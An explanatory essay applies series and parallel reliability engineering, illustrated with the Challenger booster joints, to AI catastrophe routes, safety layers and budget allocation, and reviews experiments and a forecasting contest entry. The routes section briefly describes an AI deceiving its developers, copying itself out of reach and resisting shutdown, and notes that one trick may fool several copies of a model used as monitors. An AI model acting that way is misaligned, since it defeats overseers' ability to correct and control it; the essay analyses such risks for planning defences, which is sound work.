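# Series and parallel safety structure in AI catastrophe risk

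## Series and parallel systems, and how AI catastrophe fits them

Reliability engineering is the study of how likely a machine is to keep working, based on the reliability of its parts. It distinguishes series systems, which work only if every component works, from parallel systems, which work if at least one component works. A chain is a series system because it fails if any link breaks. An airliner that can fly on either of its two engines is a parallel system with respect to engine failure.

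Preventing a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) involves both series and parallel structures. A catastrophe here is an event that kills a large share of humanity or permanently ends humanity's control over its future. AI could cause one in several distinct ways, and humanity has to avoid them all, so the ways are in series. Humanity may have several safeguards against each one, and these are in parallel when one working safeguard is enough. The engineering ideas apply fairly directly to AI, and people can repeat some of the mistakes engineers have made with them.

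### The two product formulas

Let R₁, R₂ and so on up to Rₙ be the probabilities that each of n components works throughout some period, such as one flight or one decade. Suppose also that the components are independent, which means that the failure of one does not change the probability that another fails. Course notes from Auburn University give the series formula for that case:

R(series) = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ

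The parallel formula, which appears in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *ETL 1110-2-560* (2001), a technical letter on reliability, starts from failure. A parallel system fails only when all of its components fail, so its failure probability is the product of theirs:

R(parallel) = 1 − (1 − R₁) × (1 − R₂) × … × (1 − Rₙ)

If three components each work 90% of the time, a system that connects them in series works 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of the time, while one that connects them in parallel works 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 99.9% of the time. The series system fails 271 times as often. Adding a fourth component of the same quality lowers the series figure to 65.6% and raises the parallel figure to 99.99%.

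A series system is at most as reliable as its worst component, and a long one needs very reliable components. Ten components in series must each be about 98.95% reliable for the system to reach 90%. A parallel system is at least as reliable as its best component.

Most real machines combine series and parallel structure. SARS's *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems*, a British handbook on military reliability, gives the example of a lorry with four rear wheels on each side, any three of which can carry that side's load. The lorry needs both sides, so it is a series system made of two redundant groups. If each wheel holds with probability 90%, independently of the others, each side holds with probability 94.8% and the lorry with probability 89.8%. AI catastrophe is similarly a series system that contains parallel groups.

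### Independence and common-cause failure

Both product formulas assume that components fail independently, but real components often don't. NIST's *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"*, a page in the US standards agency's handbook, lists independence among the assumptions of the series model. The lorry's wheels don't fail independently, because when one fails, the other three on that side carry more weight and each becomes more likely to fail.

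Common-cause failure, in which one condition makes several components fail together, is a worse problem. A flood, for example, can disable both the main generator and the spare beside it. Even a small common cause can make a parallel system much less reliable. Suppose the three components in the earlier example still fail 10% of the time each, but 1 percentage point of that 10% comes from a shared event that disables all three. Testing each component alone would show no change in its reliability. But the chance that all three fail is now about 1.07%, compared with 0.1% when their failures were independent. The system is almost eleven times as likely to fail, and nearly all of that risk comes from the shared event.

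The same shared event slightly helps a series system. With the three components in series, the chance that all of them work rises from 72.9% to about 74.4%, because when failures coincide, fewer occasions have any failure. If the three always fail together or not at all, series and parallel systems both work 90% of the time. Wrongly assuming independence therefore makes redundancy look better than it is, but usually underestimates the reliability of a series system. Experimenters have measured how much dependence there is between failures in redundant software.

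### The Space Shuttle's booster joints

The two solid-fuel boosters that helped lift NASA's Space Shuttle off the pad had both structures. Technicians assembled each booster's motor from four segments at the launch site, which left three "field joints" per booster and six in all. Hot gas escaping through any one joint could destroy the vehicle, so the six joints formed a series system. Each joint had two rubber sealing rings, called O-rings, one behind the other. The designers meant either ring to hold the gas by itself, which would have made the two rings a parallel system. On January 28, 1986, gas burned through the lowest joint on the right booster of the shuttle Challenger. The vehicle broke up 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven people aboard died.

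The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* recounts that the contractor, Morton Thiokol, based the booster on the Titan, an Air Force rocket with one O-ring in each joint, and added a second ring as a backup. Thiokol first proposed two different kinds of seal, a face seal and a bore seal. Its engineers expected better redundancy from that pair because different manufacturing tolerances governed each seal and each responded differently during assembly. In effect, they were arguing for independence. Thiokol later switched, with NASA's agreement, to two seals of the same kind, both bore seals. The original design needed tapered pins that would probably have popped out at ignition, and the double bore seal made assembly much easier.

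*The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, traces the problem to the metal around the rings. At each joint, a tongue on the upper segment fitted into a groove on the lower one. Thiokol expected ignition pressure to press the tongue against the inner wall of the groove and squeeze the rings tighter. In September 1977, engineers filled a motor case with water at about one and a half times flight pressure, and the tongue and the inner wall bent apart. The thin wall of the case had swollen outward more than the thick, stiff joint and pried it open. This movement, which engineers called "joint rotation", took pressure off both rings at once.

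NASA was slow to change the joint's official status. It graded hardware by the worst result of a failure. "Criticality 1" marks an item whose failure could lead to the loss of the crew or the vehicle, and "1R" marks such an item with redundant units, according to the National Research Council's outside audit of the process, *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988). NASA rated the joints 1R on November 24, 1980, even though it acknowledged in the same entry that nobody could verify the second ring's redundancy once pressure passed about 40% of its expected maximum. High-pressure tests in 1982 convinced Marshall's managers that the second ring was not a working backup above that pressure. On December 17, 1982, they changed the rating to 1, so each joint was officially treated as depending on one seal instead of having two in parallel.

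Many of the people involved still believed that the second ring was a working backup. Judson Lovingood, a senior Marshall manager, told the Rogers Commission that the joint lost its redundancy only if its parts fit badly and roughly the first 170 milliseconds of ignition had passed. Thiokol's paperwork still carried the 1R label after the accident. *The Challenger Accident* is more sympathetic to these managers than the Commission was, and argues that they had studied the joint and sincerely judged it safe. In their account, gas that got past the first ring would reach the second almost instantly and press it into place before the joint opened.

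If they were right, the joint was a parallel system for only a fraction of a second. SARS describes the same pattern in a power supply with two batteries. Either battery can meet the light load early in a mission, but the heavy load later needs both. The manual recommends drawing the batteries in series for the whole mission, because losing one early makes the later phase fail. The booster burns for about two minutes, so redundancy in the first fifth of a second likewise doesn't describe the whole flight well.

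Cold made the O-rings slower to seal the joint. An O-ring sits squeezed in its groove, and as the gap widens it has to spring back fast enough to keep touching both sides. The Rogers Commission found that the gap opened by as much as 0.029 inches at the first ring and 0.017 inches at the second, and that this movement was essentially complete 600 milliseconds after ignition. A ring at 75°F sprang back five times as readily as one at 30°F, and the coldest part of the failed joint was at about 28°F, give or take five degrees. The Commission concluded that the rings in that joint probably did not follow the opening gap. Rainwater may also have collected in the joint and frozen, and tests showed that ice could keep the second ring from sealing. This was a common-cause failure, because the same movement of the metal loosened both seals and the same cold stiffened them. Adding a third ring of the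 same rubber in the same joint might not have helped much.

In 1989, the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley estimated that the Challenger launch had at least a 13% chance of catastrophic field-joint failure at the forecast temperature of 31°F, against about 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F. They used the records of all 23 earlier flights with usable data. On the night before the launch, managers and engineers had argued about the forecast for three hours. They looked at a plot of earlier ring damage that hid the effect of cold because it left out every flight without damage. Cherry's *Challenger*, a University of Waterloo course handout, reprints the introduction to the 1989 paper.

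The series formula turns the figure for the whole flight into one for a single joint. If p is the chance that a given joint fails, and the six joints are independent, then

1 − (1 − p)⁶ = 0.13, so p = 1 − 0.87^(1/6) ≈ 0.023

Each joint had about a 2.3% chance of failing, and a flight needed all six to hold. For small probabilities, adding them comes close to the exact chance that at least one joint fails. Here the sum is 13.8%, which is slightly too high. At 60°F, the same calculation gives about a 0.34% chance of failure per joint.

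Hoadley also sat on the committee behind the National Research Council's audit, and an appendix to it, the National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, works through a similar calculation, which the committee offered purely as an illustration. It treats the joints as independent of one another at a given temperature. Within a joint it does not treat the two rings as independent. Each step there has a probability that depends on the steps before it:

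| Step in one joint at 31°F | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| Hot gas erodes the first ring | 0.95 |
| Gas also blows past the eroded ring | 0.292 |
| The second ring then erodes | 0.286 |
| The eroded second ring fails to seal | unknown; call it A |

These probabilities multiply to 0.0792 × A for each joint, so the chance of losing at least one of the six joints on the flight is 1 − (1 − 0.0792 × A)⁶. Nobody had data on A, because no second ring had failed before Challenger. If A is 0.25, the chance is about 11%, and if A is near 0.29, it matches the 1989 estimate of 13%. A Thiokol engineer had warned in July 1985 that a field joint in this condition would be a "jump ball", which gives about 22% if read as even odds. If the second ring always failed once it eroded, the chance is 39%. The estimate for the whole vehicle therefore depends heavily on how far one trusts the backup, which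 NASA and Thiokol had been arguing over for years.

Nearly all of the temperature effect comes from the first number in the table. The committee fitted a curve in which the chance of erosion falls from 95% at 31°F to about 13% at 60°F. Using the 13% with the other steps, and keeping A at 0.29, gives a 1.9% chance of failure for a flight at 60°F, close to the published 2%. The 95% is uncertain, though, because the coldest earlier launch was at 53°F. The 90% confidence interval for erosion at 31°F runs from about 50% to 100%. The committee also found no statistically significant effect of temperature on the second ring, but it had few cases, and the physical tests suggest there was an effect.

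The flight records also illustrate how to check for independence. Gas blew past the first ring of a field joint in 1.5% of the cases without erosion and 28.6% of the cases with it. If erosion and gas blowing past the ring were independent, these percentages would be about equal.

Temperature affects all six joints, as well as the two rings inside each. Treating the joints as independent makes sense once the temperature is known. Across many launches they are dependent, because cold weather weakens all of them at once. The Rogers Commission noted that other joints on Challenger had similar gaps and temperatures. A reliability estimate averaged over warm and cold days would have understated the risk on the morning of the launch, when every joint was weak.

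### Routes and layers

A route is a distinct way AI could lead to catastrophe. Writers divide the routes differently, but four come up often. One is deliberate misuse, as when a terrorist group uses an AI model to design and produce a pathogen deadlier than any natural one. Another is loss of control, in which an AI system learns to deceive its developers, copies itself beyond their reach and resists attempts to shut it down. A third is war, for example if two nuclear powers rely on AI for early warning and a false alarm escalates before any human can step in. The last is a seizure of power, in which a small group uses AI systems to replace the soldiers and officials it would otherwise have to persuade, and rules permanently.

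The routes to catastrophe combine in series because safety on one does not make up for failure on another. Even if loss of control were completely solved, an engineered plague could still cause a catastrophe. The overall survival probability is the chance that no route ends in catastrophe. If the routes are independent, it is the product of the chances of surviving each.

A layer is a safeguard that could stop a route even if all the other safeguards on that route failed. On the pathogen route, the AI model might refuse to help the terrorists. If it does help, the company's monitoring staff might notice and close the account. A firm that makes DNA to order might reject the sequence, and if the terrorists get their pathogen anyway, health authorities might contain the outbreak. The terrorists succeed only if every layer fails, so the layers on a route combine in parallel.

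A safeguard counts as a layer only if it could still prevent the catastrophe after every other safeguard on the route had failed. Many useful measures fail this test. For example, a monitoring system that raises an alarm stops nothing unless somebody reads the alarm and acts on it. Detection and response are therefore two components in series within a single layer, and if each works 90% of the time, the layer works 81% of the time. Counting them as two parallel layers would wrongly give 99%.

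Layers that sit idle until an emergency need particular care because, as SARS points out, a spare part can fail unnoticed until someone needs it. The National Academies illustrate this with made-up but reasonable numbers. In their example, inspectors check a backup only every third flight, so it is available 99% of the time, and when available it fails in 5% of the cases where it has to work. Its total chance of failing when needed is 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01, or 5.95%. The item with this backup is about 60 times as likely to destroy the vehicle as another item with no backup, because the second item's failures are rare and usually mild. An emergency shutdown procedure for AI systems that nobody has rehearsed is in much the same position as that backup. It may still add protection, but probably less than its designers suppose.

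Putting routes and layers together gives one formula. For each route, let a be the chance that the threat arises at all, and let f₁, f₂ and so on be the chances that each layer fails to stop it. If everything is independent, the chance of surviving that route is

1 − a × f₁ × f₂ × …

and the overall survival probability is the product of these terms, one for each route. Suppose there are four routes, every threat is certain to arise, and each route has three layers that work 90% of the time. Humanity survives each route with probability 99.9% and all four with probability 99.6%. Now take two of the layers away from one route. The overall figure drops to 89.7%, and almost all of the remaining danger comes from the thinly guarded route, however well the others are doing. This is why the structure bears on how to divide effort.

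Dividing one route to catastrophe into several doesn't change the overall probability of survival. For example, a route that humanity survives with probability 90% can be split into two with survival probabilities of about 94.9% each, and their product is still 90%. Adding a real danger that was missing from the list does lower the product.

Independence is at least as doubtful here as it was in the booster. A war between great powers could wreck the cooperation needed to contain a pandemic, so those two routes to catastrophe are linked. Safety layers can also have hidden links. If a company uses copies of one AI model to answer users, watch for misuse and review suspicious accounts, a trick that fools one copy may well fool all three. The three safeguards look separate on the company's diagram but share a weakness, much like the booster's two rings, which were made of the same rubber and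 sat in the same flexing joint.

NIST describes a "competing risk" model for parts that can fail in several ways, where the first failure ends the part's life. Extinction fits this model because it can happen only once. The series formula still works if each route's probability is the chance that it would end in catastrophe if no other route had done so first. Adding up forecasts of which route will actually cause extinction is a different calculation, and mixing the two kinds of probability gives wrong answers.

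### Layout and logic, survival and catastrophe

"Series" and "parallel" describe how safeguards function, which is easy to confuse with how they are arranged. The second O-ring sat behind the first, but the two were intended to be parallel, with either able to stop the gas. The safeguards against an engineered pathogen also come one after another, from the model's refusal to the response to an outbreak, but they are parallel for the same reason.

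Engineers represent series and parallel structure with a reliability block diagram, in which a system works if an unbroken path of working components runs from one end to the other. Lecture slides from UMass Dartmouth (2022) describe such a diagram as "success-oriented" and call for a separate one for each function of the system. An exercise from Castanier, in *Reliability Engineering*, shows why. Two safety valves are installed one behind the other on a pipe. Both are normally open and should close automatically in an emergency. Either valve alone can stop the flow, so they are in parallel for that function. But both have to stay open to let the flow through on an ordinary day, so they are in series for that function.

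The same two components can be in series for one kind of failure and in parallel for another. SARS gives the example of two capacitors wired in a line. If either one breaks the circuit, the output is lost, so the two are in series for that fault. They are in parallel for a short circuit, because if one short-circuits, the other can still do the job.

AI safeguards also have to let legitimate users through. A vaccine researcher may face the same refusals, account reviews and DNA screening as a terrorist. If three safeguards each wrongly stop her 10% of the time, independently, she gets past all three only 72.9% of the time. Layers that are in parallel for safety are therefore in series for usefulness, which is one drawback of redundancy.

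The other confusion is about which outcome the diagram describes. A system that is in series for survival is parallel for catastrophe, since any one open route is enough to cause it. Someone thinking about how the world might end may therefore call the routes parallel and mean the same thing as someone who calls them series.

| | For survival | For catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Routes | Every route must stay blocked | Any one open route is enough |
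| Layers on a route | Any one working layer is enough | Every layer must fail |

Engineers also use fault trees, diagrams that start from a disaster and work back through its possible causes. A fault tree joins causes with "or" if any one of them is enough, and with "and" if all of them must happen together. For AI catastrophe, "or" joins the different routes to catastrophe, and "and" joins the failures of the safety layers on each route. The two kinds of diagram give consistent probabilities. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving each of three independent routes, it has a 72.9% chance of surviving all three, and the chance that at least one ends in catastrophe is 27.1%.

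## Dividing a budget among independent extinction risks

In a series system, the value of improving one component depends on how reliable the others are. Suppose humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one threat and a 40% chance of surviving another, so its chance of surviving both is 1.6%. Raising the 40% to 80% would increase the overall chance to 3.2%, while raising the 4% to 9% would increase it to 3.6%. A gain of five percentage points against the worse threat would therefore help more than a gain of forty against the milder one.

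Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, use this example to introduce the problem of dividing a fixed budget among several independent threats of human extinction, such as pandemics, bioweapons, asteroids and runaway AI. They solve the problem mathematically, then test in experiments how close people's choices come to the solution. The same mathematics applies to the separate routes by which AI could cause a catastrophe.

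### The allocation rule

Three numbers describe each risk. The baseline survival probability, s, is the chance that humanity survives the risk if none of the budget goes to it. The addressability, a, is how much each unit of money spent on the risk raises that chance. The spending, v, is the amount of money that goes to the risk, so the chance of surviving it becomes s + a·v. Returns are linear in this model, so the last million dollars raises that chance as much as the first.

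The total budget is T. The problem is to choose the amounts v₁ to vₙ, none of them negative and adding up to T, that make the overall survival probability as high as possible:

S = (s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × … × (sₙ + aₙvₙ)

Elga and colleagues also assume that the budget is too small to eliminate any single risk, even if all of it goes there.

Spending a small amount d on risk 1 raises that risk's survival probability from s₁ to s₁ + a₁d and leaves the other factors unchanged, so the product grows by the fraction a₁d/s₁. The first dollar should therefore go to the risk with the highest a/s, which is the risk with the lowest s/a.

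Elga and colleagues call the ratio s/a the "complacency" of a risk, because a higher ratio means there is less need to spend more on that risk. The ratio is the cost of doubling the chance of surviving the risk. If humanity has a 10% chance of surviving a risk and $50 million would raise that to 20%, the ratio is $50 million.

Each dollar spent on a risk raises its ratio by one dollar, because after v dollars the ratio is (s + a·v)/a = s/a + v. The best plan is to spend on the risk with the lowest ratio until it catches up with the second lowest, then to spend equally on those two until they catch up with the third, and so on until the money runs out. This is like pouring water into a tank with an uneven floor, where the deepest part fills first and the surface ends up level.

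This gives a formula. Write c for each risk's starting ratio s/a, and let k be the number of risks that get any money. These are always the k risks with the lowest ratios. If c̄ is the average of their ratios, each of them gets

vᵢ = T/k + (c̄ − cᵢ)

and every other risk gets nothing. In words, each funded risk gets an equal share of the budget, plus or minus an adjustment. The adjustment is the gap between the average ratio and its own, so risks with below-average ratios get more. The number k is the largest for which the formula gives all k risks a positive amount.

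For example, a budget of 1 might be split between two risks, A and B. Humanity has a 10% chance of surviving A and a 12% chance of surviving B, and spending the whole budget on either risk would raise the chance of surviving it by 20 percentage points. The ratios of survival chance to gain are 0.10/0.2 = 0.5 for A and 0.12/0.2 = 0.6 for B, with an average of 0.55. The formula allots 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the budget to A and 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 to B.

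| Spending on A and B | Survive A | Survive B | Survive both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 12% | 1.2% |
| All on A | 30% | 12% | 3.6% |
| All on B | 10% | 32% | 3.2% |
| Half on each | 20% | 22% | 4.40% |
| 0.55 on A, 0.45 on B | 21% | 21% | 4.41% |

When two funded risks are equally addressable, the best division of the budget leaves humanity equally likely to survive each. If one is cheaper to reduce, the best division leaves humanity safer from that one.

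### When to put everything into one risk

An even split is almost as good as the best one in that example because the two ratios are only 0.1 apart and the budget is ten times that difference. With a budget of 0.1 or less, every dollar should go to A, because A's ratio never rises above B's. Series structure therefore doesn't in itself call for splitting the budget.

Dividing the budget can be much worse than concentrating it when the ratios are far apart. Suppose humanity's chances of surviving three risks are 5%, 60% and 70%, and the whole budget would add 25 percentage points to any one of them. The ratios are then 0.2, 2.4 and 2.8 times the budget. The best option is to spend all the money on the worst risk, which raises the overall survival probability from 2.1% to 12.6%. Dividing it equally among the three raises that probability to only 7.1%.

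Unless two risks are almost exactly tied, a donor whose budget is small compared with the size of the problem should give all of it to the risk with the lowest ratio. A government with a much larger budget might raise that ratio enough that other risks deserve money too.

The ratio also improves on an even split because it doesn't depend on how the list divides up the routes. Dividing one route into two leaves the ratio unchanged if the money has the same effect on the route as a whole. Under an even split, that route would get more money simply because it now appears twice.

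### How people divide the money

In the experiments, Elga and colleagues asked people to imagine directing an organisation that works to reduce existential risk, with $100 million to divide among three independent risks. For each risk, participants saw the probability of disaster and how much spending the full $100 million on it would reduce that probability. Their goal was to minimise the chance that any of the three disasters happened, and they had to explain their choices in writing.

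The researchers generated these problems with random values of s and a, then picked 120 whose best answers covered the whole range of three-way splits, from spending the entire budget on one risk to spending a third on each. Each participant did six problems. The first experiment, in November 2023, had 783 participants from the United States after excluding those who failed an attention check.

People spread the money more evenly than they should have. Elga and colleagues measured evenness by entropy, which is 0 if all the money goes to one risk and about 1.10 if each risk gets a third. The best allocations averaged 0.83, about the entropy of a 70-15-15 split, and the participants' allocations averaged 1.03, about that of a 50-25-25 split. This comparison seems to use the average allocation for each problem, which could exaggerate the effect. If half of a group puts everything into one risk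 and the other half puts everything into another, the group's average looks balanced even though nobody split the money.

Participants also responded too weakly to low odds of survival. They correctly gave more money to risks that were cheaper to reduce, but they didn't give enough extra to risks that humanity was unlikely to survive. To measure this, the researchers fitted a simple model in which people treat s and a as two separate considerations and never combine them into a ratio. It gives each risk a score:

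w = −βₛ × (s / sum of the three s values) + βₐ × (a / sum of the three a values)

A risk's share of the budget is then e^w divided by the sum of e^w for all three risks. The weights βₛ and βₐ describe how strongly people respond to survival odds and to addressability. This model matched the average choices better than the optimal rule did, with a correlation of 0.84 compared with 0.74. Fitting the same model to the optimal allocations gives the weights people should have used. People's weight on addressability was about 80% of the optimal value, and their weight on survival odds was only about 27% of it.

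These weights give a rough estimate of how much the mistake lowers humanity's chance of survival. In the earlier example with survival chances of 5%, 60% and 70%, the fitted model predicts that people would put about 43%, 29% and 27% of the money toward the respective risks. Humanity would then survive all three with probability 8.2%, compared with 12.6% if all the money went to the worst one. The loss would be much smaller in problems where the ratios are close together.

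One possible explanation is that participants misunderstood the goal and tried to maximise the sum of the three survival probabilities. The way to maximise that sum is to put the whole budget into the most addressable risk, but Elga and colleagues found that people's choices didn't fit this pattern either.

People may instead have understood the goal but struggled with the arithmetic. A second experiment, in January 2024, tested this by giving new participants the same 120 problems, described differently. One group of 797 people saw the probability of avoiding each disaster, instead of the probability that it would happen, and how far the full budget would raise the probability of avoiding it. Another group of 492 also saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply that probability. In the example with risks A and B, the factor would be 3 for A and about 2.67 for B. The risk with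 the highest factor always has the lowest ratio, so this group had most of the calculation done for them. The three groups together had 2,072 participants.

| | Weight on survival odds | Weight on addressability |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal allocations | 3.63 | 2.98 |
| People shown the chance of disaster | 0.97 | 2.39 |
| People shown the chance of survival | 0.34 | 2.94 |
| People also shown the multiplying factor | 0.40 | 3.31 |

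Neither description helped. People's allocations in the two new groups correlated at 0.83 and 0.90 with those in the first experiment. The multiplying factors seem to have confused many people, since 59% of the group shown them failed the attention check, compared with about a third of each other group.

Elga and colleagues conclude that the description made little difference, but part of their evidence is weak. Their t-tests found no difference between the average allocations of the three groups, but they could not have found one, because three shares of a budget always average one third. The weights in the table suggest the new descriptions may even have made people less sensitive to survival odds. The correlation between people's choices and the optimal ones also fell, from 0.74 to 0.52.

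### The worst-first heuristic

Some earlier experiments seem to show the opposite mistake. *The Worst-First Heuristic* (Lewis, Feiler and Adner, 2022) found that people put too much effort into the weakest component of a series system. Its nine experiments had 3,653 participants in total, and success in each depended on two independent events.

For example, suppose two events have chances of 20% and 40%, so that both happen 8% of the time. Adding either 15 points to the 20% or 30 points to the 40% raises the chance of both happening to 14%. Lewis and colleagues expected people to prefer the 30 points because the number is bigger, but most of their participants preferred to improve the less likely event.

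In one experiment, people could win a small bonus if two events both happened, and they could raise the chance of one event by repeatedly typing "ab". Participants accepted 59% of the offers to improve the less likely event and 49% of the equally valuable offers to improve the more likely one. In another experiment, the improvement to the more likely event was one to four percentage points larger, which made it the better choice, but people still accepted it less often. People showed the same preference when they had to accept one of two equally harmful reductions, with 59% choosing to lower the chance of the more likely event.

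Lewis and colleagues excluded many participants for rushing or failing comprehension questions. In the experiment with the larger improvements, they aimed to recruit 600 people and kept 248. The participants they kept preferred the weaker event, while those they excluded leaned slightly the other way in several of the studies. When the researchers included everyone, the preference for the weaker event was still statistically significant in most of the experiments, though not in the one with the larger improvements. The bias therefore seems to occur mainly in people who are paying attention.

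The two sets of results can both be right if people notice which risk is worst but misjudge how much that should matter. With chances of 20% and 40%, a percentage point on the weaker event is worth two on the stronger, and people act as if it were worth somewhat more than that. Elga and colleagues drew their survival probabilities from a much wider range, between 1% and 99%. With chances of 2% and 80%, a point on the weaker event is worth forty on the stronger, and few people may realise the difference is so large. Lewis and colleagues found some support for this explanation in an experiment with 840 people, in which the preference for the weaker event shrank as the ratio between the sizes of the two improvements grew.

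The tasks also differed in that people dividing a budget can compromise by giving some money to everything, which they can't do when picking one of two improvements. Psychologists call the habit of spreading money evenly over the options "naive diversification". Lewis and colleagues consider whether a version of this habit, in which people try to make the two chances equal, contributed to their results.

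Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers several complete budgets, each labelled with its effect on total extinction risk, so that nobody has to compare individual projects. The 840-person experiment by Lewis and colleagues helps assess this advice. When the researchers asked participants which of two events to improve, 64% chose the less likely one. Other participants chose between two lotteries that already included the improvements, and the bias disappeared, with only 50% choosing the lottery that improved the less likely event. In a different experiment, the researchers displayed the overall chance of success beside each improvement, and a bias of about 5 percentage points remained. Complete budgets may therefore work better than a list of projects that shows each one's effect on total risk.

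It is unclear how well these findings apply to the people who set such budgets. Elga and colleagues studied members of the public and recommend repeating the work with policymakers. Lewis and colleagues tested 67 managers, using a story about a self-driving car project that needed both its sensors and its navigation software to be ready in time. The managers were at least as biased as other participants, with 87% choosing to help the component that was less likely to be finished. But the stakes were imaginary, and professional risk analysts would probably do the calculation.

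### When every risk is small

Elga posted the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a commenter, Vasco Grilo, questioned whether they matter in practice. The paper's sample problem has disasters with probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, which leaves humanity about a 0.08% chance of surviving all three. Grilo thinks the chance of surviving the near future is close to 100%, and that multiplying the survival probabilities hardly matters in that case.

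His argument uses two risks with probabilities r₁ and r₂. If spending reduces them by d₁ and d₂, the overall survival probability rises by

(1 − r₂) × d₁ + (1 − r₁) × d₂ + d₁ × d₂

If neither risk is above 10%, both brackets are between 0.9 and 1. The last term is tiny when the reductions are small. The total gain is then close to d₁ + d₂, so money should go wherever it reduces risk the most per dollar, almost regardless of how large each risk was to begin with.

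Elga largely agreed, and noted that the philosopher Toby Ord makes the same point in Appendix D of *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on existential risk. Elga also calculated that if humanity survives one risk with probability s₁ and another with probability s₂, a small increase in s₁ is worth s₂/s₁ times as much as an equal increase in s₂. With survival probabilities of 90% and 99%, raising the lower one is worth 10% more. If the lower probability is 80% instead, raising it is worth about 24% more.

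When no risk exceeds 10%, the difference is at most about 11% however many risks there are, since 1/0.9 is about 1.11. Having many risks does make Grilo's sum less accurate as an estimate of the total gain. With ten independent risks of 10% each, humanity has only a 34.9% chance of surviving them all, and cutting any one risk by one percentage point raises that chance by about 0.39 points instead of a full point. But the value of work on all ten risks shrinks equally, so the ranking of projects stays the same.

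A correction of 11% is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. In a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Ord warns that his figures are only meant to show the right order of magnitude. Estimates of addressability are probably no more precise. If one project might be twice or half as cost-effective as another, finding out which is far more useful than adjusting for baseline survival.

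The objection is much weaker for someone who thinks one of the risks is large. If humanity has a 50% chance of surviving one route to AI catastrophe and a 99% chance of surviving another, raising the chance of surviving the more dangerous route by one percentage point is worth almost twice as much as doing the same for the other. Forecasters disagree enough about AI risk that some should make this correction and others can ignore it.

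### Diminishing returns

Under the linear model, it is also best to spend nearly the whole budget on one risk when the risks are small. If humanity survives each risk with probability at least 90%, and the budget can't eliminate any of them, then every ratio s/a is more than nine times the budget. Spending the whole budget on one risk raises its ratio by less than about 11%, so a risk whose ratio starts 12% above the lowest gets nothing.

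Few people would want to divide a real budget that way, mainly because returns usually diminish. The first few million dollars spent on a neglected risk can pay for the most promising work, and later money has to go to less promising work. Elga and colleagues acknowledge that linear returns are unrealistic in most cases. They used linear returns to simplify the mathematics and told participants to assume them. When returns diminish, each dollar should still go wherever it raises a survival probability by the largest fraction, but that fraction falls faster as spending on a risk grows, so it becomes better to fund another risk sooner.

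Suppose there are two risks, of 10% and 5%, and each billion dollars spent on a risk halves it. Humanity starts with an 85.5% chance of surviving both. With $2 billion to spend, the best plan puts $1.5 billion into the larger risk and $0.5 billion into the smaller. This leaves each at about 3.5% and raises the chance of surviving both to 93.1%. Spending everything on the larger risk gives 92.6%, and so does dividing the money equally. The participants' habit of spreading money around would do little harm here. When all the risks are small, the case for funding several of them comes mostly from diminishing returns rather than from the series structure.

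## Estimating AI catastrophe route by route

To divide effort between routes, a planner needs some idea of how dangerous each one is. In March 2023 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy opened an essay contest about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual job as well as a human professional. One of the contest's two questions was how likely humanity would be to suffer an existential catastrophe from losing control of an AGI system, if someone develops AGI by 2070 (Schukraft and Favaloro 2023).

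One entry, *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, put the answer at 5.7%. It also gave a 6.0% chance of an existential catastrophe from AGI that humans still control. The entrants used "existential catastrophe" to mean human extinction, or a collapse or dystopia from which humanity would probably not recover within a thousand years.

### Sorting the catastrophes

The entrants tried to sort every AGI catastrophe into categories that don't overlap and leave nothing out. One category, loss of control, covers cases where humans cannot limit, redirect or stop an AI system's actions, whether or not the system is seeking power. It includes military AI that accidentally escalates a conflict.

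The other category covers AI that humans control but misuse. It includes engineered pandemics, nuclear war, new weapons, permanent dictatorship and propaganda that destroys public trust. It also includes futures in which humanity permanently commits itself to mediocre values or institutions.

Some of these placements are debatable. Competitive pressures that overwhelm humanity's ability to steer the future sound like loss of control, but the entrants put them outside that category. War can fall inside or outside it, depending on whether anyone intended the escalation. In one mixed case, a misaligned AI spreads confusion that leads to a nuclear war, and the entrants count the whole catastrophe as loss of control.

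### How the entry reached its numbers

The calculation starts from Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. In May 2023 its users gave a 38% chance that the human population would fall by at least a tenth within some five-year period before 2100, and a 46% chance that AI would be the cause if such a catastrophe happened. Multiplying these gives about a 17% chance of an AI catastrophe before 2100. The entrants then divided by 65%, their figure for the chance of AGI by 2070, and got a 26% chance of an AI catastrophe if AGI arrives by then.

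Next they drew a tree of scenarios that branches four times:

- Competition between AI developers or countries is either intense or mild.
- AI improves beyond human level either quickly or slowly.
- Either one AI system or several end up dominant.
- The AI either tries to do what its operators want ("aligned") or does not ("misaligned").

This gives sixteen scenarios, and the probability of each is the product of the probabilities along its branches. The most likely scenario combines intense competition, slow improvement, several dominant systems and misaligned AI, and its probability is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.65, or about 14%. All of these probabilities are conditional on a catastrophe happening.

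For each scenario, the entrants judged how likely humanity was to recover from the catastrophe and how likely the catastrophe was to involve loss of control. By their estimates, an average of 35% of the catastrophes involved loss of control, and about 63% of those were unrecoverable, compared with 35% of the others. They reasoned that people who still control an AI system will probably have some way to limit the damage. In a survey of AI misuse, the Center on Long-Term Risk likewise rates each scenario's likelihood separately from its chance of ending in existential catastrophe.

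Multiplying everything by the 26% gives the final estimates:

| | Loss of control | Other AGI catastrophes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |
| Recoverable | 3.3% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| Total | 9.1% | 16.9% | 26.0% |

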